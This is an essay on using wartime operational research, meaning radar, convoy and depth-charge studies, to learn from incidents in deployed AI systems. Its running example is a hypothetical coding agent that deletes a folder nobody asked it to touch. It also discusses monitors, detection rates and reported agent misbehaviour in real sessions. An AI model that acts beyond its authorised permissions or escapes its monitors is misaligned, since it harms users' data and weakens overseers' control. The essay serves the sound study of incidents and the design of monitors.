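# Operational research methods for learning from incidents in deployed AI systems

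## What is operational research, and what would it study in deployed AI?

Operational research ("operations research" in American English) is the scientific study of operations in progress to help the people who run them make better use of the resources they already have. It began in Britain shortly before the Second World War, when scientists worked beside air force officers to find out how best to use radar. Analysts could apply the same approach to artificial intelligence by working alongside an organisation that runs an AI system, studying records of what the system does in real use, and reporting their findings soon enough for the organisation to change how it uses the system. They would mainly study occasions when something went wrong, or nearly did.

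### Radar and the air exercises of 1938

By the end of July 1935 an experimental radar on the Suffolk coast could detect aircraft at up to 39 miles, and by 1938 a chain of five stations stood ready in south-east England. The equipment worked, but *Operations Research and Systems Analysis* (Miser, 1980) reports that an air exercise in the summer of 1938 gave disappointing results because nobody had worked out how to combine radar and fighter aircraft into one system. A. P. Rowe, who led the radar development work, therefore proposed research into the operational side of the system, as opposed to the purely technical side, and the new work became known as operational research.

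The problem was how to use radar readings once operators had made them. A station measured an aircraft's distance well but its direction badly. Staff had to reconcile reports from several stations, plot a single track and pass it to the controllers directing the fighters, while the aircraft kept moving. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that a small team under E. C. Williams studied this chain and found that the best way to fix a position was to take the distances from two stations and see where they crossed. The team also found that airmen with six months of daily practice were better radar operators than the scientists. A second group watched the controllers at work in the operations rooms. The air force adopted most of that group's recommendations at once, and in 1939 the head of Fighter Command asked for a section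 to stay at his headquarters permanently.

The practice is a little older than the name. From 1936, a few officers and one scientist ran trials at Biggin Hill on how to guide fighters to an intercept, which the Air Ministry history counts among the earliest examples of operational research.

### What the definition contains

Most early practitioners accepted the definition in *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), which describes operational research as a scientific method that gives executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, had both worked in the US Navy's wartime research group.

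In operational research, an operation is something that repeats. Statistics are of little use without many reports on roughly similar events, so the method at first worked best on operations such as bombing raids on one type of target. It suited classical naval battles badly because they were few and complicated, and their outcomes depended on many independent factors. AI systems produce many similar events, since one product may handle the same sort of request many thousands of times. A rare catastrophe of a new kind would be harder to study this way, as naval battles were.

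Somebody also controls the operations, and the analyst serves that person. Morse and Kimball distinguish operational research from engineering by whom each advises. An engineer advises those who build equipment, while an operational researcher advises those who use it. Their simplest example concerns soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing and suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. If rinsing takes one minute and washing three, two washing tubs can serve 40 soldiers an hour, while two rinsing tubs can serve 120. With three washing tubs and one rinsing tub, each stage can serve 60, so 50% more soldiers get through with no new equipment. The effect on the queue was even larger, with no line forming at all on most days, because a queue tends to grow once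 it forms and a small increase in capacity at the right point can prevent it.

Any soldier in the line could have seen the answer, and perhaps some did, but the analyst could take it to someone who would listen and could move the tubs. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer whom the Air Ministry history quotes on this point, held that a study counts as operational research only if those responsible for the operations asked for it. By that standard, much research on AI incidents is not operational research, however useful it is, because outsiders do it from public reports and no operator has asked for it.

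Finally, the analyst informs decisions but does not make them. Executives must also weigh politics, morale and other factors that are hard to measure. Morse and Kimball even say that a report should contain conclusions but usually no recommendations. The British teams were evidently less strict, but they too remained advisers.

### A coding agent that deletes files

The terms needed for AI are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands. A programmer asks it to repair a failing test. While doing this, the agent deletes a folder of data that nobody had asked it to touch.

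The agent is a deployed AI system, because it does real work. The term covers work for customers, for the public or for the developer's own staff, and leaves out systems that engineers are still training or testing. The deletion is an AI incident: an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its users or operators had authorised. It would remain one if the programmer restored every file from a backup a minute later, since nobody had authorised the deletion. (Regulators and incident databases each draw this boundary in their own way.)

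A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the folder had been read-only, the agent's command would have failed, and an analyst would have recorded a near miss. Near misses are worth collecting because they are likely to be more common than disasters and can have the same causes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends logging them along with other signs of weakness, such as repeated retries, unexpected stops and human corrections.

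Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in sessions, tasks or hours. Dividing the number of incidents by the exposure gives a rate. The count alone means very little, since twelve deletions in a hundred sessions would be far more serious than twelve in ten million. Sessions in which the agent could only read files don't count as exposure here, because it could not have deleted anything. Exposure matters just as much when the count is zero. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several reasons why a system might have no recorded harm without being safe: people may have used it little or cautiously, not reported what happened, or been lucky.

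A monitor is an automated check that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags some of them for review. In the example, it might flag any command that deletes files outside the project folder. A tactic (the military term) is a way of using an existing system that its operators can change without training a new model. They could instruct the agent to ask before deleting anything, remove its permission to write outside the project, make the monitor more sensitive, or have a person approve certain commands. Training a better model is the equivalent of building a better radar set. This distinction is less sharp for AI than it was for radar, because a paragraph of new instructions can change an agent's behaviour a good deal. It still separates changes an operator can make in an afternoon from those that may take a developer months.

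### The working cycle

The procedure that Morse and Kimball describe runs in a loop, and the coding agent can be taken round it with invented numbers.

The analysts start by collecting field data, which are records of real use such as logs, transcripts, users' complaints and incident reports. Suppose these records cover a month with 40,000 sessions and 12 unauthorised deletions.

The next step is to choose a measure of effectiveness, the number used to judge the operation. One candidate is deletions per 10,000 sessions, which is 3 here. The number of files permanently lost might be better. If the measure ignores how much work the agent gets done, switching the agent off would improve it. Morse and Kimball thought that choosing the measure often solved much of the problem, and that the executive had to help choose it.

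The analysts then look for factors that affect the measure. Suppose that in 10,000 of the sessions the programmer had switched off the prompt that asks for confirmation before each command, and that 9 of the 12 deletions happened in those sessions. The rate is 9 per 10,000 with the prompt off and 1 per 10,000 with it on. This difference does not establish that switching off the prompt causes deletions, because programmers who switch it off may also give the agent long and messy jobs, and those jobs may explain the higher rate. Operational data come from events that were not arranged as experiments, and Morse and Kimball warn that applying naive statistics to them can lead to serious errors.

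The remedy is to change a tactic and measure the effect. The manager in charge of the agent might restore the confirmation prompt, for deletions only, in a randomly chosen half of the sessions that now run without it. The analysts then measure again and compare the two halves. If the half with the prompt has fewer deletions, the manager can extend the change to all those sessions. The next round of reports will show whether the gain lasts or whether programmers have learned to click "yes" without reading.

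Operational research also differs from ordinary record-keeping in its emphasis on speed and explanation. A rough analysis in time for a decision may be worth more than a thorough one that comes too late, and in Morse and Kimball's experience the big improvements often came from the first quick survey of a new field. They regarded a study as complete only when it had gone beyond correlation and explained the result in terms of the people, equipment and organisation involved, because only an explanation lets researchers predict what will happen when conditions change.

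It is easy to study incidents without using the findings to change how a system runs. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) surveys AI tools that help engineers keep computer services running, and counts as learning only cases where the verified outcome of an incident changes later operation. Few systems qualified. Several used past failures to diagnose new ones, which is useful, but their results did not lead to tested changes in how the service ran.

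### Customers, staff and tests

Many of the best-documented AI cases of 2026 arose in developers' internal use of their own systems or during testing, rather than in products that customers were using. An analyst has to keep the three settings apart. A developer's engineers may give an agent wider permissions and harder tasks than any customer would, and may record everything it does. Testers often choose tasks because they might provoke bad behaviour. Ten deletions under such conditions prove that the agent can delete files without permission, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it does so for customers, because the exposure differs in kind. Testing can also cause a real incident if the agent reaches a real system outside the test.

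### How this differs from neighbouring work

Testing before release lets engineers choose the tasks, repeat them and know the right answers in advance. Once a system is in use, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, people observe it mainly through the data it produces, and it is an open question when that data can be used to judge how well the system performs. Operational research faces this uncertainty, but it lets researchers study users' real tasks, habits and shortcuts.

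An accident investigation explains why one event happened, while an operational study looks for what a whole set of events have in common and which change would make them rarer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between causal analysis of single incidents and analysis across many, and adds that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Researchers need both kinds of work. They can use figures to identify the missing prompt as the place to look, but they still have to read the transcripts to see why the agent treated the folder as disposable.

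The name causes the most confusion, because many people now know operational research only as the mathematics of scheduling and optimisation. Miser singles out two areas of that mathematics that grew explosively after the war, queueing theory and linear programming, which is a method for finding the best allocation of limited resources. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2022), in *OR, DevOps, and LFI*, admits to having thought of the field as logistics problems for business schools until he read a history of its wartime origins. He calls the wartime work "a kind of proto-DevOps", after the practice of bringing the people who write software closer to those who run it. He also saw a strong likeness to the "learning from incidents" movement, whose members study how engineers actually work in order to improve both software and operations. The likeness is one blogger's observation, but it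 is a good one, and it suggests that companies running AI systems already use some of the method.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Recent papers do apply operations research to AI, but in the later sense of the term rather than the wartime one. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents need more formal structure as they gain more freedom to act, and that operations research can supply it. The proposed tools are hard constraints, generative models whose workings engineers can audit, and robust optimisation, in which the designer picks the decision rule that does best against the worst conditions within a stated range. The paper mentions learning from near misses, and its design feeds evidence from deployment back into the system. However, it is conceptual and focuses mainly on designing a safe system in advance, whereas a wartime analyst would have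 started with recent incident reports. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations* (Dai and Swaminathan, 2026) makes "OM for AI" one of three pillars of a research programme. OM stands for operations management, the study of how organisations run their production and services.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is the closest match to operational research in substance, though it uses another name. It proposes that operators monitor AI systems in the field, sort incidents into a structured taxonomy and run a "failure reporting, analysis, and corrective action system", so that reliability grows as corrections accumulate. This covers most of the working cycle of operational research, but with less emphasis on having analysts work alongside operators and on finding easy changes of tactics.

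No established school applies wartime operational research to AI incidents, so doing this means adapting an old practice to a new subject. The adaptation is plausible because Morse and Kimball expected their methods to work in industry and government, provided that data could be obtained and somebody had the authority to act on the results. They thought road traffic was a promising subject and home heating a poor one, because the heating industry was too fragmented for anyone to gather the figures or carry out a solution. AI lies somewhere between the two. A developer that runs an agent for its own staff holds the logs and can change the permissions the same day. The situation is much closer to home heating when thousands of firms run the same model, each with its own instructions and records.

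## How did wartime analysts turn field reports into better tactics?

Many of the clearest cases come from the war at sea, where German submarines (U-boats) and aircraft attacked merchant ships supplying Britain and its forces. The physicist Patrick Blackett formed research groups at the Admiralty and at Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines. Morse and Kimball's book describes several British and American cases, from the first reports to the change in tactics.

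### Guns that rarely hit their target

Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Some ships received anti-aircraft guns in response, but the guns were expensive and also needed elsewhere. The gunners had little training and shot down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks. Morse and Kimball report that the argument over whether to keep arming the ships lasted nearly a year.

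Analysts settled the question of whether to keep the guns by changing the measure of effectiveness. The guns were there to protect the ship, which they could do by spoiling a pilot's aim, even without shooting down the plane. Analysts therefore compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not, either because they had no gun or did not use it. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, reports that in low-level attacks, 25% of the ships that did not fire sank, compared with 10% of those that did. The results for dive-bombing were similar. Morse and Kimball estimated that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by a factor of more than 2. The observed factor was 2.5, and the ships kept their guns.

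The analysts were right to change the measure, but their comparison is weaker evidence for the guns than it appears, because the ships that fired were not chosen at random. A crew that saw the aircraft coming had time to man the gun and turn the ship, while a crew caught by surprise could do neither. As an invented example, suppose that surprised ships sink 40% of the time and alert ships 10%, with or without guns. If every ship that fired was alert and half of the others were caught by surprise, 10% of the ships that fired would sink, compared with 25% of the others. These losses match the analysts' figures, even though the guns in this example have no effect.

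A fairer test would have compared all ships with guns to all ships without them, in the same waters and months, whether or not the guns were fired. Morse and Kimball report no such comparison. They do say that attackers bombed less accurately when guns were firing, which fits their explanation, although a surprised ship is also easier to hit. The guns probably helped, but the observed benefit was not far above the break-even point, so a moderate bias could have changed the answer.

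A later American study was more careful about this. US submarines had received an electric torpedo that left no visible wake but ran at 29 knots, compared with 46 for the older steam torpedoes. To compare the two, analysts used attacks made in one four-month period by submarines under a single command. They left out attacks from more than 4,000 yards because crews tended to fire the electric torpedo from closer in, which would have made it look better than it was. Steam torpedoes were better by a factor of 1.14 against merchant ships and 2.5 against escort vessels, while electric ones seemed better by a factor of about 1.2 against large warships. In attacks on merchant convoys, enemy escorts counterattacked equally often and accurately whichever torpedo the submarine had used, so the missing wake gave little protection there. The analysts estimated that an all-electric submarine force would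 have sunk about 100 fewer merchant ships in 1944, probably without saving any American submarines. They recommended keeping the electric torpedo for large warships.

### The depth setting of aircraft bombs

Coastal Command first attacked submarines with ordinary bombs, which exploded on the surface and did little damage. It then adapted depth charges for use from aircraft, since these explode at a chosen depth. Crews could not change the depth setting just before an attack, so they had to use one setting for every attack. Some squadrons chose 150 feet, presumably because they expected the submarine to have dived. This made no sense, because a crew could not see a submarine at 150 feet, and an explosion that deep would only shake one near the surface. The next setting, 50 feet, was a compromise, and people argued about it for another year.

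Deep settings for depth charges were based on the average attack. According to Naval Gazing, the average submarine had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft attacked, and it dived at 2 feet per second, which suggests a setting of 100 feet. HistoryNet describes similar reasoning in the US Navy, which had settled on 75 feet. But a submarine that has been under water for 50 seconds has also had time to turn, so the aircraft's crew no longer knows where it is and will probably miss at any setting.

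The analysts therefore asked which attacks had a good chance of succeeding, and checked the reports to see how common these were. In 40% of attacks the submarine was on the surface when the charges fell, and in another 10% part of it was still visible. These were also the accurate attacks, but a charge set for 50 feet exploded too far below the submarine (Naval Gazing puts its lethal radius at 25 feet). Morse and Kimball report a calculation that a 25-foot setting would at least triple the average chance of success. The new setting became standard, along with an instruction not to attack a submarine that had been under water for more than half a minute. Within a few months, attacks were more than twice as effective.

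It is unclear how much of this was due to the setting, because the second instruction could have raised the success rate without sinking any more submarines. Suppose 100 attacks sink 4 submarines, all of them among the 50 attacks on visible targets. If pilots stop making the other 50 attacks, the rate doubles from 4 in 100 to 4 in 50, but the number of submarines sunk stays the same. To separate the two causes, an analyst would compare only attacks on visible submarines before and after the change. A company would face the same difficulty if it restricted what its coding agent could do and, in the same week, told its staff to stop giving the agent risky jobs.

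A third possible cause is the weapon itself. The historian Colin Baxter says the aerial depth charge filled with Torpex, a powerful new explosive, finally gave Coastal Command a war-winning weapon against submarines. Accounts also differ on the size of the gain. Naval Gazing reports that the depth setting changed from 100 feet to 25 and the success rate rose sevenfold from 1%. The case for the shallow setting is still strong, because it rests on simple geometry as well as the later results, but the evidence does not establish how much of the gain came from the new setting.

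### Convoys and the exchange rate

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys guarded by warships, and the authorities disagreed about how large a convoy should be. Large convoys tended to be slower and put more strain on the ports. Morse and Kimball analysed attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942, after the U-boats had begun to hunt in packs. For each attack they had the numbers of merchant ships, escorts (c) and U-boats (n), and the losses on each side.

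They first found that the number of merchant ships sunk in an attack did not depend on the size of the convoy, over a roughly threefold range of sizes. The average numbers of escorts and submarines were fairly constant across that range, so they were not hiding an effect of convoy size. The measure that mattered was the percentage of ships lost among all those crossing the ocean. An attack that sinks 3 ships destroys 10% of a convoy of 30 but only 5% of a convoy of 60. Large convoys would still have been a mistake if U-boats had found them much more easily, but Naval Gazing notes that they were only very slightly easier to spot.

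The number of escorts did make a difference. Merchant ships sunk per attack rose in proportion to the number of submarines and fell roughly in proportion to the number of escorts. Submarines sunk per attack rose in proportion to both. With a and b as constants:

merchant ships sunk = a × n / c

submarines sunk = b × n × c

Morse and Kimball define the exchange rate as enemy losses divided by one's own. Dividing the second line by the first gives

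exchange rate = (b / a) × c²

The number of submarines cancels out of the exchange rate, which rises with the square of the number of escorts because each extra escort both protects merchant ships and helps sink submarines. Doubling the escorts halves the merchant ships lost in an attack and doubles the submarines sunk, so the exchange rate becomes four times as good. This was also a reason to use larger convoys, since with half as many convoys to guard, the same escort fleet could give each one twice as many escorts.

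The formulas are rough. Morse and Kimball warn that they fail for very small and very large numbers, and that the inverse relation did not seem to hold for convoys with a single escort. Grouping the attacks by number of escorts also partly grouped them by number of submarines, so the figures fluctuated. Heavily escorted convoys may also have differed in other ways, such as their commanders' experience.

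A great advantage of this study was that the authority in charge of convoys had asked for it and could test the prediction. The authority increased the average size of convoys, and the gain was much larger than the analysts had predicted. The exchange rate became so bad for the Germans that their submarines left the North Atlantic convoys. However, the data came from a period before small aircraft carriers began to sail with the convoys, and the carriers must have contributed to what followed. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Report No. 51*, the US Navy's statistical review of the Atlantic submarine war, divides the campaign into seven periods because tactics and weapons changed so often. Any comparison of results before and after one change is likely to include the effects of several others.

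### Blackett's variational method

Blackett gave a general form to this kind of reasoning in his *Notes on the Methodology of Operational Research*, a wartime memorandum that INFORMS's *The Origins of OR* dates to 1943. A complete theory of an operation would need more facts than anyone has. The variational method starts instead from how the operation is going now, and estimates how the result would shift if one factor changed slightly. If the result Y depends on factors x₁, x₂ and so on, then for small changes

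ΔY ≈ (∂Y/∂x₁) Δx₁ + (∂Y/∂x₂) Δx₂ + …

Each term in brackets is the change in Y for a unit change in one factor while the others stay fixed. The analyst has to estimate these terms. The factors to act on are those that have the largest terms and that the operator can easily change.

Analysts can get the estimates from past records, because conditions vary by chance from one operation to the next. Morse and Kimball describe a mail-order firm that sold to poor rural families, who paid on delivery. Its records showed that refusals rose sharply with the time between order and delivery. Evidently, when delivery took too long, the families spent the money on something else. The firm reorganised its selling methods and lost fewer sales.

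When chance variation is too small to learn from, the operator can change something on purpose. Allied forces switched radar sets off for periods to see how results changed. Traffic researchers narrowed roads to learn what widening them would do, because narrowing is much cheaper. They assumed that a small change in either direction has a proportional effect.

The convoy formula shows why the changes must be small. When the number of escorts rises slightly, the number of ships lost per attack falls by about the same percentage, so 10% more escorts should mean about 10% fewer losses. The formula gives 9%. But if an analyst applies the same approximation to a doubling of escorts, it predicts no losses, whereas the formula predicts half the former losses.

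Morse and Kimball describe a more basic limit of past data. Once crews find a tactic that works, nearly all of them use it, so the records contain few attempts at anything else. If every squadron sets its depth charges to 50 feet, for example, there are no attacks at 25 feet to compare. The analysts could find the better setting only by combining records of where the submarines were with a calculation of what an explosion would do. Morse and Kimball call a completely new combination of actions a "mutation" of the operation. They recommend looking for one through mathematical analysis of the whole operation or discussions with the people who carry it out.

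### Counting the cost

A device can work and still be a bad use of resources. Early in the Atlantic war, some merchant ships carried nets hung from booms to stop torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85% of the Germans' electric torpedoes but only 20% of the air-driven type. About 60% of the torpedoes on U-boats were electric and 40% were air-driven, so the nets should have stopped 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 20% = 59% of the torpedoes that struck them. Because the nets covered three-quarters of the ship, they should have stopped about 44% of the torpedoes that would otherwise have hit it.

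The nets were very expensive, slowed the ships and used up fuel. After 590 ships had been equipped, analysts looked at the 25 of them that U-boats had torpedoed. Ten had their nets in use, twelve did not, and the status of the other three was unknown. Based on what normally happened to torpedoed ships, the analysts expected seven or eight of the ten to sink, and concluded that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. The initial cost of the whole programme, excluding maintenance, was about twice the value of those ships and cargoes. The analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

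Ten ships are a small sample, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because the nets would have had to save nearly all of the ships that the analysts expected to sink just to repay the initial cost. But twelve ships did not have their nets in use. If their crews had used them with the same success, the programme would have just about covered its initial cost. The programme therefore failed partly because of how crews used the nets, or because they found them too troublesome to use.

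Analysts needed a common unit to compare different kinds of damage. In a British study of damaged cruisers, they measured each casualty by the months the ship was out of service, and counted a sinking as 36 months because a replacement took about that long to build. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties, but a torpedo casualty meant about three times as many lost months as a bomb casualty. Most of the cruisers lost to bombs sank because near misses had damaged their hulls under water. The analysts concluded that new cruisers needed better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the waterline.

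Analysts used the same approach to compare four uses of aircraft against U-boats by the number of merchant ships saved. Morse and Kimball's figures cover the last six months of 1942. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under attack or threat of attack | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic | 4 to 5 |
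| Escorting all convoys routinely | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The first figure comes from comparing threatened convoys that had air protection with those that did not. Convoys were under threat only about a tenth of the time, so aircraft that escorted all of them saved about a tenth as many ships per sortie as aircraft that escorted only threatened ones. The bombing raids sank no submarines in port, but they delayed repairs and kept U-boats from the sea for a total of about 15 submarine-months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the 1,100 bombing sorties saved about 12 ships.

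A hundred sorties over the Bay of Biscay sank about half a submarine and delayed others by about one submarine-month, which saved roughly one ship. A U-boat lasted about ten months on patrol and sank about eight ships in that time, so sinking half a submarine saved about four more, for a total of five. Morse and Kimball also valued a sunk submarine by the time the Germans needed to train a replacement crew. That took about six months, which they valued at about six ships, so half a submarine was worth three and the total was four.

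They rounded generously here. At 0.8 ships a month, six months come to 4.8 ships, and the patrols then saved only 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.8 = 3.2 ships per hundred sorties, hardly more than routine escort. The rounding does not matter under their own rule, which was to work in "hemibels", steps of about a factor of three (the square root of ten), and to treat two tactics as equally good unless their results differed by at least that much. Biscay patrols and routine escort were therefore about equal. The gap between protecting threatened convoys and bombing the bases was a factor of 30, too large to come from rounding. Some of it might be bias, since the convoys that aircraft could reach may have been safer for other reasons, but a bias that large is hard to believe.

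The analysts concluded that a small force should protect threatened convoys, and a larger one could send some aircraft to the Bay of Biscay. Bombing the bases could still make sense for bombers on loan from other work, since those aircraft could not escort convoys or patrol the Bay.

Calculations like these did not always convince people. In February 1943 the British Cabinet's committee on anti-submarine warfare considered a paper on the value of long-range aircraft. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) calculates from that paper that one Liberator, a long-range bomber, was worth about 16 ships saved. Opponents dismissed the argument as "slide rule strategy", and Blackett complained that Whitehall had "an allergy to arithmetic". But the naval and air staffs studied the figures and renewed the request for more aircraft.

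### Sweep rate and the enemy's reply

The number of submarines that aircraft sight in a month depends on how long they fly and how many submarines are there to see. To measure how well a single aircraft searches, analysts had to remove both effects. Let C be the number of sightings, T the hours flown, A the area in square miles, and N the estimated number of submarines in it. The operational sweep rate is

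Q = (C / T) ÷ (N / A) = (C × A) / (T × N)

The sweep rate is the area that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour. The Bay of Biscay covered 130,000 square miles. Suppose that in one month aircraft fly 2,600 hours, 10 submarines are present and crews report 60 sightings. The sweep rate is 300 square miles per hour. The next month, the hours and the submarines both double, and crews report 48 sightings. The sweep rate has fallen by four fifths, to 60 square miles per hour, so something has gone badly wrong, but a commander who looked only at sightings would see a drop of just a fifth.

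An aircraft that can detect a submarine at a distance R on either side, while flying at speed v, searches a strip 2R wide, so its theoretical sweep rate is 2Rv. At 150 knots and a range of 10 miles, that is 3,000 square miles per hour. In the Bay of Biscay, the actual rate in early 1942 was about 300 square miles per hour. Morse and Kimball attributed a factor of perhaps five to the submarines staying under water by day, when most of the aircraft flew, and the remaining factor of two perhaps to tired lookouts and similar causes. By contrast, some submarines hunting merchant ships achieved almost exactly their theoretical rate of 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day, so they had nothing to gain from training better lookouts.

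The sweep rate for the Bay then rose and fell twice. In spring 1942 a few British squadrons began to attack at night with radar and searchlights. The rate rose for daytime flights too, because U-boat crews no longer felt safe on the surface at night and came up more by day. The Germans replied with receivers that picked up the British radar early enough for a submarine to dive. As these came into use, the rate dropped abruptly in late summer to about a fifth of its earlier value. Several months later the British fitted a shorter-wavelength radar that the receivers could not detect, and by midsummer 1943 the rate had recovered. It fell again after the Germans sent out fewer submarines, told their crews to stay under water as much as possible and, in the autumn, obtained receivers for the new radar.

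A monthly chart of the sweep rate let commanders see when a measure was losing its effect and needed replacing. Admiral Ernest King, who headed the US Navy, wrote in his final report in 1945 that the side that countered quickly had a clear advantage, and that operational research had sped up American reactions in several critical cases.

A fall in the rate could have other causes, however. Badly maintained radar or bored lookouts would also lower it, and the number of submarines present was an intelligence estimate that might be wrong by a factor of three. Analysts also had to rule out chance. Morse and Kimball give an example from three months of anti-submarine flying, in which the hours flown per sighting rose from 520 to 583 and then 667. The apparent decline rests on only 17 sightings. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected at a constant rate, gives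 about 0.17. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about nine times in ten.

Sometimes the problem was where the aircraft flew. In one coastal region the sweep rate was only a third of that in neighbouring regions, even though aircraft flew many hours there. Crews made most of their submarine sightings close to shore, which could have persuaded planners to send still more aircraft there. To correct for exposure, analysts divided the sightings in each zone by the hours flown there. They found that an hour's flying in the inner zone yielded only a tenth as many sightings as an hour in the outer zone, yet the inner zone received three-quarters of the hours and the outer zone less than 1%. The analysts calculated that moving 2,000 hours a month outwards would roughly double the sightings, provided that the submarines did not change their behaviour. The submarines became more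 wary once aircraft appeared, and the outer zone's advantage shrank from a factor of ten to about three. Flying there was still worthwhile, although patrols had other duties that favoured staying near the shore.

Knowing where to search could even make a seemingly useless device effective. The magnetic detector could find a submerged submarine from the air, but only at about 100 yards, so its search rate was between a fiftieth and a hundredth of radar's. Crews spent thousands of fruitless hours searching the North Atlantic with it. Analysts then recognised that U-boats were passing submerged through the Strait of Gibraltar, which was narrow enough for the detector's short range. Aircraft began patrolling a line across the strait, and their contacts led to the sinking of two U-boats within two months and a third soon afterwards. No other U-boats tried to pass for over six months.

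The average patrol aircraft flew for hundreds of hours, over six months or more, before its crew sighted a submarine, so commanders could not have got such results by asking experienced airmen. HistoryNet quotes Morse as saying, "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew." His group therefore had to compare reports from all the crews. Morse and Kimball distrusted expert opinion even where experience was plentiful. They wrote that people remember the exciting event and forget the others, which makes the views of a few dozen veterans an unreliable basis for research. They still wanted to know exactly what those veterans had done, and found that some important facts came out only when a trained analyst questioned the crews in person.

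## What should be measured when an AI system is in use?

The number of AI incidents that an operator hears about depends on how much people use the system, how often it goes wrong, and how likely somebody is to notice and report it:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × probability of detection and reporting

The number of incident reports depends on how much people use the system, how often it goes wrong, and what share of incidents the operator hears about. Wartime analysts handled the same three factors when they corrected submarine sightings for the hours flown and the number of submarines present. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions in a month, with 300 incidents per million. If the operator hears about one incident in three, it should expect 100 reports. If 200 arrive the next month, people may have used the agent twice as much, the agent may have gone wrong twice as often,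 or the operator may have installed a monitor that catches two thirds of incidents instead of one third. Only a higher incident rate would mean that the agent, or the way people use it, had become more dangerous.

Exposure rises when more customers use the agent or let it work for longer. The incident rate depends on the model, its instructions, its permissions and the jobs people give it, so the rate can rise simply because staff now trust the agent with harder work.

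The probability of detecting an incident can change suddenly when monitoring changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. Its incident counts from before and after that change are not comparable. A company may also detect an incident long after it happens. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, Anthropic found an April 2026 incident in its testing only after it began searching old transcripts in late July, two days after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A chart of incidents by month would have omitted the April incident until then.

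If nobody is monitoring a system, no reports should be expected, however badly it behaves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, adds that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. The absence of flags during those months is therefore not evidence of safety. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse, which does provide some evidence of safety.

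Detection usually takes several steps, and each can miss incidents. Suppose a company logs 90% of sessions, its monitor flags 60% of the incidents in the logs, a second filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive. Together, these steps catch only about 35% of incidents (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each seems tolerable on its own.

An analyst must also decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open question. For example, if an agent misreads one instruction and deletes forty folders, the analyst could count the one fault an engineer has to repair or the forty folders the owner lost. The simplest rate is the share of sessions with at least one incident. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports its results this way, with severe cases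 of two behaviours each appearing in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. However, if sessions grow longer, this rate can rise while the rate per hour of work stays the same.

### Choosing a measure for a monitor

A hypothetical company's coding agent runs 2,000,000 sessions in a month. The company's monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm an incident in 200 of those. The company wants to know whether the monitor works well.

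Flags are the easiest thing to count, but their number depends as much on the monitor's sensitivity as on the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an early version of one monitor flagged 0.3% of the company's internal traffic, while a later version, which reasons in writing before it decides, flagged 1%. The later version also did better on most test sets, so some of the extra flags were probably useful, but the agents had not necessarily behaved any worse. A team that managers reward for flags can raise its count by making its monitor more sensitive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such monitors, warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm reviewers.

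Counting only confirmed incidents removes false alarms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that a language model extracted 29,896 episodes of apparent misbehaviour from 20,574 real coding sessions, and that a second check kept only 16,118 of them. Some of the rejected episodes involved behaviour that the developer had not objected to, or failures that nobody could judge from the log. But the number of confirmed incidents is a poor measure of how useful monitoring is. If the company narrows the agent's permissions and incidents become rarer, the monitoring team will have less to confirm and will seem less useful. Judging a monitor by the number of incidents it catches repeats the mistake of judging a merchant ship's guns by the number of aircraft they shot down. Reviewers also make errors. In its checks on the tasks used to train its models, Anthropic found that staff had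 wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

Harm averted is the measure closest to the monitor's purpose. A monitor that checks actions after the agent has taken them may detect an incident without averting any harm, and OpenAI tells developers that stopping a conversation does not undo what the agent has already done. But nobody observes the harm that would have occurred, so a team can inflate its results by assuming the worst in every case. For trivial harms, the company could let a random half of the flagged sessions continue and compare the losses with those in the half it stopped, but this would be unethical where the harm might be serious.

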